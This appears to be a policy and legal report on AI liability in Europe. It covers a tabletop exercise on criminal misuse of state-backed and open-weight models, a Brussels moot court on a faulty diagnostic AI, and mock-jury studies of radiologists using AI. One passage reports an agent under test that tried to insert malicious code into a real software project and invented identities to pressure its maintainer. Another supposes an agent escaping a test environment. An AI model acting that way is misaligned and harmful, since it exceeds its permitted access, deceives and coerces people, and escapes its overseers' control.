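This is a conflict of interest within the forum itself. It differs from lobbying because the officials would lose something by ruling against the company even if it never contacted them. The conflict also worsens the two earlier problems, since ministers can delay declaring a crisis or accept a reassuring assessment, and each decision would look reasonable by itself.

The cabinet is also accountable for backing this developer, and parliament, an auditor or a court might ask why it did so and what checks it made first. The officials all played cabinet members, so the exercise could show the ministers' discomfort but not whether any of those bodies would have got an answer.

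State backing does give a government more leverage over a developer, because it can attach conditions to the money or withhold the next instalment. A government with no stake has only the general law. States have long owned companies they also regulate, and they usually handle the conflict of interest by giving the two jobs to different bodies. For general-purpose AI models, the EU already has a body outside national cabinets, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on developers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and, as a last resort, restrict or recall a model.

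The Commission partly shares this conflict. In its action plan on AI and cybersecurity, the European Commission (2026) promises to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate frontier AI before release, and also refers to the need to support and scale up frontier AI. A separate office with its own staff would help, provided the people promoting European models could not overrule it.

France is a real example of a state committing itself to a domestic product. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government barred its staff from using tools such as ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data, and required them to use a French model. Protecting data is a good reason for the rule, but if criminals later misused that model, ministers would have to consider suspending a tool their own departments depended on.

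### What the open-weight model does to the five questions

The competitor's model weakens the answer to all five questions. A government can expect FlowGPT's developer to keep watching for abuse and to close criminals' accounts, but the competitor loses control of its model on the day of release, so its duty to prevent harm shrinks to the release decision. It is also hard to say what a careful developer would have done before that day, because *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. The paper proposes that a rigorous risk assessment determine how openly a developer releases a model, which would give a court something to judge the decision against.

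The government has little standing to demand an explanation from the competitor, which may be in another country and has received no government money. Even a cooperative developer could truthfully reply that it does not know who is using the model.

Investigators also lose much of the evidence when criminals run a model on their own computers instead of through its developer's service, where the developer can log their requests. Investigators then have only the traces on victims' networks and whatever equipment the police can seize. The Paris Peace Forum warns that malicious use is already moving to open-weight models and that developers therefore see less of it. Logs have limits even for a model like FlowGPT, because resellers collect fraudulently created accounts and sell anonymous access to them. A log may therefore lead only to the reseller.

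Proof becomes harder with two equally capable models, because each developer can argue that the attackers used the other one. FlowGPT's developer can also argue that the criminals would have done the same damage with the free alternative. That defence fails for attacks that happened before the competitor's release, so investigators would need to date each attack. Even a confirmed link to a model might not settle who is responsible. In a contribution to the Paris Peace Forum paper, Interpol notes that AI may be only one enabling factor in a broader criminal scheme.

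Compensation would probably be harder to get from a company that gives its model away than from FlowGPT's developer, which has assets and government backing. Such a company may have little money and no European office. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that releases a model to attract customers might not qualify for the exemption, but someone would still have to find it and sue it. Victims and their insurers would bear most of the loss.

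In reality, open-weight models had not caught up by July 2026. According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, admitted that it was behind the frontier, and the model probably lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. The second turn is still worth rehearsing because an open-weight model only has to reach the level of today's most dangerous models eventually, and after that nobody can withdraw it.

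### Which remedies still work

The first column below lists measures that came up in the exercises. The other two give an assessment of what each measure could achieve when criminals access a model through its developer and when they have already downloaded it.

| Measure | FlowGPT | Open-weight competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the model | The developer can close accounts and disable features | Copies that criminals have downloaded keep working |
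| Use public funding or contracts to get information | Works while the developer needs the money | The government has no contract to use, and the developer has few records of misuse |
| Test the model independently | Requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power | Anyone can test it, but a bad result cannot bring it back |
| Review and strengthen critical systems | Works | Works |
| Warn the organisations most at risk | Works, and the developer's logs may reveal targets | Works, but relies on reports from victims |
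| Act jointly with other countries | Allies can put pressure on the developer together | Can slow the spread, if they agree quickly |

Independent testing is the only measure that becomes easier in some respects. An institute can download the competitor's model and study it without asking permission, and hospitals and power companies can use the results to learn what to defend against.

Strengthening defences works in both turns because it does not depend on any developer. The officials wanted national agencies to review in advance how exposed critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks, since without a baseline they could not decide what to protect first. Much of the necessary work is familiar because, as Hakmeh (2026) points out in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, AI has made attacks easier to carry out but most still exploit old weaknesses. However, this approach shifts the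 duty and the cost to potential victims. A hospital that has to replace its old computers pays for a risk that a developer created, unless the state contributes.

Some companies still have partial control over an open-weight model. Websites can remove the files, and cloud providers can cut off customers who use the model for attacks. A government can order companies to take these steps, though neither stops criminals who have a copy and their own hardware. The police can also pursue brokers who sell modified models by subscription, since they advertise and are therefore easier to find than people who only download a file.

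### What has happened since

The officials' priorities included agreed escalation thresholds, an independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks, and using public funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. Germany has made visible progress on evaluation. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. The decision carried out a 2024 commitment and came three weeks before RAND published its findings, so it was not a response to the published report. The institute had started work in Berlin by the end of August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

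Germany's AI Security Institute will have no regulatory powers. Interest groups argued for this because they expect developers to cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them, much as electricity companies talk to the E-ISAC. Wählisch (2026) warns in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute that relies on companies for access may hesitate to criticise them. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action and when to inform the public. This would let the institute stay on good terms with developers while another body acts on its findings.

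The conflict of interest could return inside the institute, which, according to Pralle and colleagues, will assess the opportunities of advanced AI for Germany as well as the risks. Wählisch warns that it could become an extension of industrial policy without stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. Evaluators also need to be accountable to someone. In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The British institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. To its credit, it disclosed the incident itself, but a more embarrassed institute might not have.

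France already had an evaluation institute, INESIA. It has presented work on how AI affects the security of critical information systems, according to *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. In the autumn, the national computing research institute Inria launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

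European evaluators may still lack access to the most important models. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* describes how Europe was left without access to Claude Mythos, an American model that can find exploitable software flaws by itself. *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US government refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation.

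Procurement has the same weakness, because foreign developers can do without any one European government's business. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain. A government can press hardest on the developer it funds, but it also has the most reason to protect that developer. It should therefore secure its rights to information in the first contract, before it has anything to lose by using them. Germany has so far declined a simpler use of its buying power. In October it decided not to make suppliers disclose AI-written code in the software the state buys, as Hesse (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung*.

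The nearest step on escalation came from the EU, so it applies to the Netherlands as well. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the EU simulated cyberattacks on ports and railways that grew into a full crisis. The aim was to test its Cybersecurity Blueprint, a plan for responding to cyberattacks that sets out who is responsible for what, according to Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*. This exercise also took place before RAND's findings appeared. Even with the Blueprint, ministers would still have to decide when to act against the developer of a model that the attackers had used.

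## The Brussels moot court on a faulty diagnostic AI

On 22 May 2024, the judge in a Brussels moot court had to decide what a developer owed the people its AI had harmed, a question RAND's players never had to settle. A legal team from the University of Vienna ran the moot as a workshop at Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), a conference on technology law. The defendant was AI4MIND, a fictional company whose software reads MRI scans to help radiologists detect prostate cancer and suggests treatments. In the scenario, eighteen patients learned that their diagnoses were wrong and sued both the company and the clinic that used its software.

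The judge, Lorraine Maisnier-Boché, held AI4MIND liable because it had not told users about the limits of its model. *AI Liability in Health* (Saillant, Henne and Maisnier-Boché, 2024) gives both sides' arguments and the judge's reasoning. One workshop with one judge cannot predict what real courts will do, but anyone can check the reasoning against the law the EU later adopted.

### The evidence and the arguments

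The organisers gave the participants a detailed description of AI4MIND's dataset and its data governance and transparency measures. They also handed out key provisions of the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which was not yet law. One group argued for the patients and another for the company. Another participant assisted the judge, and the two drafted the verdict after two rounds of argument and rebuttal.

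All eighteen patients had similar Middle Eastern origins. They suspected that the company had not tested its model enough for bias, and complained that it had not been open about the model's limits for different ethnic groups. They said the wrong treatment had caused psychological distress, which itself needed treatment.

AI4MIND replied that it had tested and validated the model rigorously. It argued that no such tool is free of risk, and that errors could come from unforeseeable factors or doctors' mistakes. It also stressed that the software only assisted medical staff, who made the final decision.

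The point about rigorous testing would matter more in a negligence case. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The patients had to prove that the product was defective, that they had suffered damage, and that the defect had caused the damage.

### How the judge reached the verdict

The judge accepted that the software was a product and readily found that the patients had suffered damage. They had undergone unnecessary treatment, which carries risks for a healthy person. They had also paid for it and suffered emotional distress and severe depression.

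The two sides disagreed most about the defect. The patients argued that AI4MIND should have trained its model on data from people of more varied ethnic origins. The judge agreed that a clinic could foreseeably use the software on such patients, and the directive requires courts to consider foreseeable use. But the judge sided with AI4MIND on this point, holding that under established case law on computer programs, a developer has no duty to include such data unless the customer has asked for it or requested a customised system.

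AI4MIND lost because its documentation did not tell users that the company had neither trained nor tested the model on ethnically varied data. Medical device law requires certain information in the instructions for use, and the judge expected the EU's AI Act to add duties on transparency and human oversight, because the software would count as high-risk. The judge thought the omission could breach both sets of rules. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

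The remaining issue was causation, which the judge found for two reasons. First, the EU's highest court held in *Schufa* that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders give it a determining role. By analogy, the judge treated the software's output as a decision of its own, regardless of the radiologists' liability. Second, the judge relied on a presumption of causation for cases so technically or scientifically complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the link.

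The presumptions decided the case, because without them the patients would have needed an expert to show why the model misread eighteen particular scans and how each error led to treatment. The judgment quotes the conditions for the presumption on causation but does not explain how the patients met them. The *Schufa* argument is also weak, since that case concerned data protection rights, not who caused an injury.

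The judgment also does not discuss what the radiologists would have done with a warning. If the defect was a missing warning, whether it led to the harm depends on their response. They might have ordered more tests, or they might never have opened the manual.

The published account also doesn't compare the model's error rates between ethnic groups. Suppose the clinic had used the software on 600 patients of Middle Eastern origin and 2,400 others, and it had wrongly reported cancer in 18 of the 600 and 72 of the 2,400. The error rate would be 3 percent in both groups, so the ethnic make-up of the training data would be an unlikely explanation for the errors. Eighteen claimants with a shared origin are a good reason to look for bias, but a court would also want to know how many other patients the software misdiagnosed.

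### The same case under the adopted directive

The European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) in October 2024, and the article numbers in the judgment match the final version. The directive covers products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products from before that day, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

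Software that AI4MIND was already selling in 2024 would therefore stay under the old 1985 rules. That could change if the company substantially modified it later. Under the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, a substantial change counts as a new launch, whether it comes from a software update or from an AI system's continuous learning.

The patients would probably still succeed on the question of damage. The directive covers personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Severe depression could qualify if a doctor certified it and it affected the patient's general health, but ordinary distress would not. Each of the eighteen would need medical evidence, whereas the moot treated them as a group. National law determines whether they could also recover money for pain and suffering.

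A patient who paid for unnecessary treatment but suffered no injury would be in a weaker position. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), neither purely financial loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. A patient therefore could not claim merely because the model was less accurate for people of his ethnic origin.

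On defect, the adopted directive is less favourable to AI4MIND than the moot was. A product is defective under the directive if it does not offer the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. The judge's rule about customers who have not asked for particular data seems better suited to a contract dispute between a clinic and its supplier, because the patients had no contract with AI4MIND and could not have asked for anything. The directive also bars a manufacturer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract.

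Adding a warning to the manual would not necessarily have changed the moot's verdict, because under the recitals warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the model performed much worse on patients whom European clinics see every day, a court could find it defective even with a clear warning. AI4MIND could reply that instructions help determine what people may expect, and that a tool sold for a limited group of patients should not be judged by its results on others. That argument would be stronger if the software refused to analyse scans of patients outside that group.

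**Causation and proof.** The directive contains five presumptions, and the developer may rebut any of them. The last column shows how each one applies to the facts of the moot.

| Article | What the patients must show | What the court then presumes | AI4MIND's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Did not arise, because the organisers supplied the evidence |
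| 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The judge relied on this |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the harm | A defect | Unlikely to help, because a wrong diagnosis can look plausible |
| 10(3) | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link | Would suit a finding that the model was inaccurate for these patients |
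| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The judge relied on this for the causal link |

Article 10(4) is the most useful for claims about AI. Many national courts require a high degree of probability before they accept a fact as proved, but under this article the patients need only show that the defect was a likely cause. They do not have to explain how the model works, or even which of its features make the link hard to prove. They do still need some evidence for the presumption to apply. Error rates for different groups of patients could establish that a defect was likely, and AI4MIND could use the same figures to rebut the presumption if the rates did not differ.

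The moot left out the dispute over obtaining such figures. Under Article 9, patients who have presented a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the developer may have to compile new documents. A developer that refuses faces the presumption in Article 10(2)(a).

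This makes withholding evidence riskier for AI4MIND than for the developer in the invented case of the bank's agent. But the bank's customers would gain little from the directive even if the bank were in the EU, because their loss would probably count as purely financial.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

Governments had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by a law firm, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

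Germany seems to be on time. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules will cover apps, software and AI there from 9 December. Austria is behind. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that its government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

A delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a patient generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. A patient in Austria, where the moot's organisers are based, might therefore have to rely on the old national rules for a product launched that month. Judges should interpret those rules in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot invent a presumption that national law rules out.

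The new laws may also differ where the directive is meant to make them uniform. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a less demanding test for "excessive difficulties", so patients there might find it easier to use Article 10(4). Finland also denies manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI4MIND would struggle to use that defence anywhere, since researchers have long known that models can fail on groups missing from their training data.

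The AI Act, the judge's other legal basis, does not yet fully apply either. Legislators postponed its high-risk duties for medical devices to August 2028, so a court could not presume a defect in software sold in 2027 from a breach of those duties. The patients could still rely on Article 10(2)(b), because medical device law already requires suitable instructions, but they could cite fewer breaches.

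Those duties might not apply to medical software even in 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, the Council and Parliament declined to do so in their May 2026 deal on the AI Act. Instead, they empowered the Commission to limit the Act's application where device law offers equivalent protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by the end of July.

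The same idea remains in a separate reform of medical device law, on which Parliament's health committee has now taken a position. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection bodies, warns that the exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from inspecting products, but the exemptions would also affect compensation, because each mandatory safety rule that legislators remove is one fewer rule whose breach lets a court presume a defect. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the Commission could adopt specific requirements later, which might restore some of that protection.

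### What the absent clinic would have changed

The organisers assigned the clinic's liability, including any malpractice by its doctors, to a separate trial. This kept the workshop manageable but meant that nobody had to divide the blame. Mock juror experiments have since tested how people divide blame when a radiologist and an AI disagree.

The judge reasoned that a developer need not train its software on particular ethnic groups until a customer asks. On this reasoning, somebody at the clinic should have asked, so the verdict moved part of the duty to the clinic, which was not in court to answer for it. The clinic knew who its patients were and could have checked whether AI4MIND had tested the software on similar people.

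The clinic also had later chances to prevent the harm. Doctors normally confirm a suspicious prostate scan with a biopsy before treating someone for cancer. If eighteen healthy patients received treatment, either the clinic skipped the biopsies or something went wrong with those too. A judge who heard both cases together would have wanted to know which, and might have concluded that the software's error was only a small part of the cause.

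Under Article 13 of the adopted directive, AI4MIND could not reduce what it owes the patients by pointing to the clinic's mistakes if a defect in its product also caused the damage. This protects patients from two defendants who blame each other. AI4MIND's argument that doctors made the final decision would therefore fail unless the doctors were the only cause.

Suppose each patient's damage came to €40,000, or €720,000 in total. AI4MIND would have to pay all of it, even if the later trial found the clinic half responsible. The company could then try to recover €360,000 from the clinic, but only under national law, because the directive's right of recourse covers only manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. If the later trial found that the doctors would have made the same diagnoses without the software, AI4MIND would have paid €720,000 for harm it did not cause.

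Splitting the case also divides the evidence. The *Schufa* analogy depends on whether the software's output had a determining role, and the clinic's records might help answer this by showing whether the radiologists formed their own view before reading the output. But Article 9 applies to the parties in the case, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Patients can usually get their own medical files, though these may not record what the software displayed or when the doctor looked at it.

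The directive may also discourage a clinic from fixing the problem itself. If the clinic substantially changed the model by retraining it on its own patients' data without AI4MIND's involvement, it could become liable as a manufacturer. Asking AI4MIND to do the work would be safer, and the moot's judge expected the clinic to do that.

### What the withdrawn directive would have covered

The patients would also be suing the clinic without the help of the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 alongside the new product liability rules but withdrew in 2025. The directive covered fault-based claims, including those against organisations using an AI system. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output.

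Claims outside the Product Liability Directive now depend on each country's ordinary law. These include most claims against a clinic or employer that merely uses an AI system, claims by companies, and claims for discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. National law may well provide a remedy, but the claimant cannot rely on the EU's presumptions.

The Product Liability Directive may also fail to cover harm during testing. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. If an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and damages someone's files, the directive may therefore not apply, even if the developer made an obvious mistake. Hugging Face could not have used the directive after the July 2026 attack in any case, because only natural persons can claim under it.

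Members of the European Parliament debated the withdrawn rules on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that parts of it have yet to take effect.

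Kokalari reasonably objects to adding rules before anyone has seen the existing ones work. But the AI Act mainly sets obligations for companies and lets authorities fine them, neither of which pays for anyone's treatment. Reviving the 2022 proposal would not fill every gap either, since it would only have made existing national claims easier to prove. Which party to hold responsible is still undecided. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the Parliament, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

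### An American mock trial without logs

In a 2024 mock trial at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity event, witnesses had to establish what an AI had done. Participants in the Brussels moot, held the same year, took this for granted. Sandbox Labs AI describes the trial in *Exploring Future of AI in Legal Disputes* and also proposes simulated trials as a service for start-ups, so it has some reason to present the exercise as useful.

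The claimant was Bob Flex, a fictional cage fighter who secretly collected dolls under the name Ken Carson. Thieves had stolen customer orders that a doll shop stored unencrypted with a cloud company. An AI tool called Nosy Neighbor, which gathers information on celebrities, connected the two names and revealed the hobby on live television. Flex lost endorsements and public appearances, and sued the company behind the tool for violating his privacy under California law.

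Flex's expert witness, Dazza Greenwood, tested the tool and concluded that the stolen orders had contributed significantly to its inference. Under cross-examination, Greenwood conceded that the tests took place two years after the broadcast. The company had kept too few logs and other records to show what data the tool had used at the time. Its chief executive, played by Hoyt Kesterson, admitted using data from the dark web and prioritizing speed to market over thorough logging.

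Nosy Neighbor's lawyer then argued that nobody had proved that the tool relied on stolen data, since it might have connected the names using legitimate sources. This defence relied partly on the company's own poor records. The audience, acting as the judge's law clerks, could not agree on who should win. Some thought the doll shop was responsible for the breach, but neither the shop nor the cloud company was a defendant. As in Brussels, the exercise left out organisations that might have shared the blame.

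The Brussels patients did not face this difficulty, because the organisers had described the dataset. If the patients had needed logs that the developer never kept, the Product Liability Directive might have helped. Under its recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function required by law. The rule would not help Flex, even in Europe, because the directive does not cover loss of privacy alone.

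Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Nosy Neighbor's lawyer had argued that the company should not be liable for an inference its tool made from public data. She could not now argue that the tool had acted by itself, but she could still dispute that the inference was unlawful, argue that the doll shop was at fault, or point out that Flex could not prove where the information came from.

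AB 316 would not have affected AI4MIND's main defence either. The company argued that its software had too little autonomy to be responsible, because a doctor always decided. The Brussels judge used the idea of an autonomous decision to connect the company to the harm, whereas the Californian law stops companies from citing autonomy to deny that connection. Under either approach, Flex would still need the missing logs to show how much a particular output influenced the doctor or which records the tool used.

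## Mock jury experiments on radiologists who overrule an AI

The Brussels judge explained why AI4MIND was liable, but a single verdict can't show whether the company would have avoided liability if the manual had included a warning. A mock juror experiment can test that kind of question by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the case. The groups should then be alike on average in things such as age or trust in doctors, so if one group blames the defendant much more often, the likely reason is the fact that differs between the versions.

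Real lawsuits rarely allow such a comparison. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice claims settle privately and the others can take years. No two patients' cases differ in only one respect, either. A team led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University has therefore invented lawsuits against radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. The team chose radiology because AI has advanced further there than in other areas of medicine.

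### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

The team's first experiment appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Of its 1,334 American participants, 652 read about a patient with stroke symptoms. Doctors scanned the patient's brain to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes a bleed worse. The radiologist missed a bleed, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a missed lung cancer. The error delayed treatment and the patient died, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

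Each participant read one of five versions and answered a single question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the patient. The percentages of "no" answers come from *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

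| Version of the case | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

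In the bleed case, the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found what the radiologist missed than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). If the AI's finding made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in a hundred. In the cancer case, the gap was 13.5 points. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share did not differ reliably from the share with no AI in either case (p = 0.33 for the bleed and 0.77 for the cancer). So unless jurors hear about error rates, contradicting the AI hurts the defense of a radiologist who misses something, while agreeing with it doesn't reliably help.

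More than half of the participants blamed the radiologist even without an AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes an explanation from Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice lawsuits in Illinois. Once somebody has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it for themselves, and they are hard to persuade that a trained specialist should be forgiven for missing it. An AI's alarm makes the radiologist's position worse, because the AI flagged the abnormality when the radiologist was reading the image.

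In the bleed case, disclosing the error rates reduced blame by 24 points when the AI had found the bleed and by 16 when it had missed it. In the cancer case, blame fell by only 6 and 7 points, and with about 136 people reading each version, chance could easily produce differences that small. The evidence that disclosure protects radiologists therefore comes mostly from the single bleed case. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes as differing in severity.

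### What the error rates mean

The false discovery rate is the share of an AI's alarms that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its all-clears that are wrong.

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 scans, 100 of them abnormal. It catches 87 percent of the abnormal scans and correctly clears 89 percent of the normal ones. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites both rates from a review of AI systems for chest X-rays.

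| | Abnormal scans | Normal scans | Total | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI raises an alarm | 87 | 99 | 186 | 99 ÷ 186 = 53% (false discovery rate) |
| The AI gives an all-clear | 13 | 801 | 814 | 13 ÷ 814 = 1.6% (false omission rate) |

The rates that participants saw, 50 percent and 1 percent, are therefore realistic for a good system. They also depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 scans were abnormal, about 93 percent of the alarms would be false, although the AI would be no worse at reading each scan. A rate from a different kind of hospital could badly mislead a jury, and a hospital will not know its own rate unless it has tracked the AI's errors.

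Bernstein thinks disclosure works because people tend to believe AI is "magic" and gets everything right. This explanation fits the version in which the radiologist overruled the AI, but it fits less well when the AI also missed the bleed, since those participants already knew it made mistakes. They may have reasoned instead that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see.

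It is also debatable whether a 50 percent false discovery rate should help the radiologist at all. At that rate, a patient whose scan the AI flags has an even chance of a bleed, which is a reason for a doctor to look extremely carefully before clearing the patient for a drug that makes bleeding worse. A patient's lawyer could argue this and add that the AI catches 87 of every 100 abnormal scans, but the participants heard only the false discovery rate.

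### Reading the scan twice

In the second experiment, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, the AI always flagged the brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist always concluded that there was no bleeding. The two versions differed only in the workflow. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

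The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the images once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when the radiologist read them twice (p = 0.0002). Given the group sizes, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), an article from the *American Journal of Managed Care*, notes that the double-reading figure is close to the figure without AI. That comparison is looser because the participants were in different experiments.

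The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury. The double reader was arguably more at fault, having had a second chance to find the bleed after the AI flagged it. The experiment did not examine why participants thought otherwise. Two readings may look more careful than one. This seems more likely than the explanation in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, because this radiologist had rejected the machine's finding.

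In the double reading, unlike the single one, the radiologist also looked at the scan twice and formed a first opinion without the AI. According to the preprint, either difference could explain the result. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result visible both times, would help separate them. If the independent opinion is what persuades jurors, a second look after the AI's alarm gives a hospital little added protection.

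Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer but should reduce a radiologist's liability for a missed diagnosis, and that each practice has to decide whether this is worth the time. The researchers also expect a first reading without the AI to improve accuracy by making radiologists less likely to fix on the AI's answer, but neither mock jury experiment tested this. Patients benefit if double reading catches more bleeds. Otherwise, the hospital has spent the extra time only on legal protection, and an injured patient is less likely to be compensated.

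The protection also depends on records, because a radiologist in court would have to prove that the first reading took place before the AI's result appeared. The hospital's software must therefore log both. But a log of times and conclusions might look much the same whether the radiologist studied the scan or glanced at it to satisfy the procedure, so a hospital could be blamed less for its errors without making fewer of them.

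### Pressure to agree with the AI

Baird worries that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with an AI, because a lawyer will use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. Following every alarm is then the safe choice for them, but it makes patients anxious, leads to unnecessary scans, and makes health care more expensive for everyone. In the worked example, a radiologist who never overruled the AI would send 99 healthy people for further tests.

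Some evidence suggests that records add to this pressure. In the 2023 study by Bernstein and colleagues, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times, both without AI and with results from what they believed were real AI programs. For eight healthy patients whom the fake AI had marked as abnormal, they wrongly asked for a follow-up scan 51.4 percent of the time without the AI, 80.5 percent when they expected the AI's results to be deleted afterwards, and 86.0 percent when they expected the results to be kept in the patient's file (p = 0.03 for the difference between the last two). Most of the increase came from seeing the AI's answer, and a small part came from knowing that others could see it later. The study can't show how large the effect is in practice, because it had only five radiologists and they faced no risk of a lawsuit.

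A hospital could relieve the pressure by deleting the AI's results, but a patient with a missed bleed might then never learn that the AI had flagged it. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images. This is better for accountability, although it probably makes some doctors more cautious than they should be.

Mock jurors judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice when that advice was standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants rated accepting the advice 5.77 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 3.87. When it had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were closer, at 5.09 for accepting and 4.55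 for rejecting. The first gap cannot be attributed to the AI alone, because a doctor who rejected the standard dose had also departed from normal practice.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated this experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. German doctors also thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it (5.31 against 6.03). When the advice was unusual, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent in every group. So doctors probably face the most pressure to agree with an AI when it recommends what most of them would do anyway. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.7. People may have become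 less impressed by AI, but participants in the two experiments were also recruited differently.

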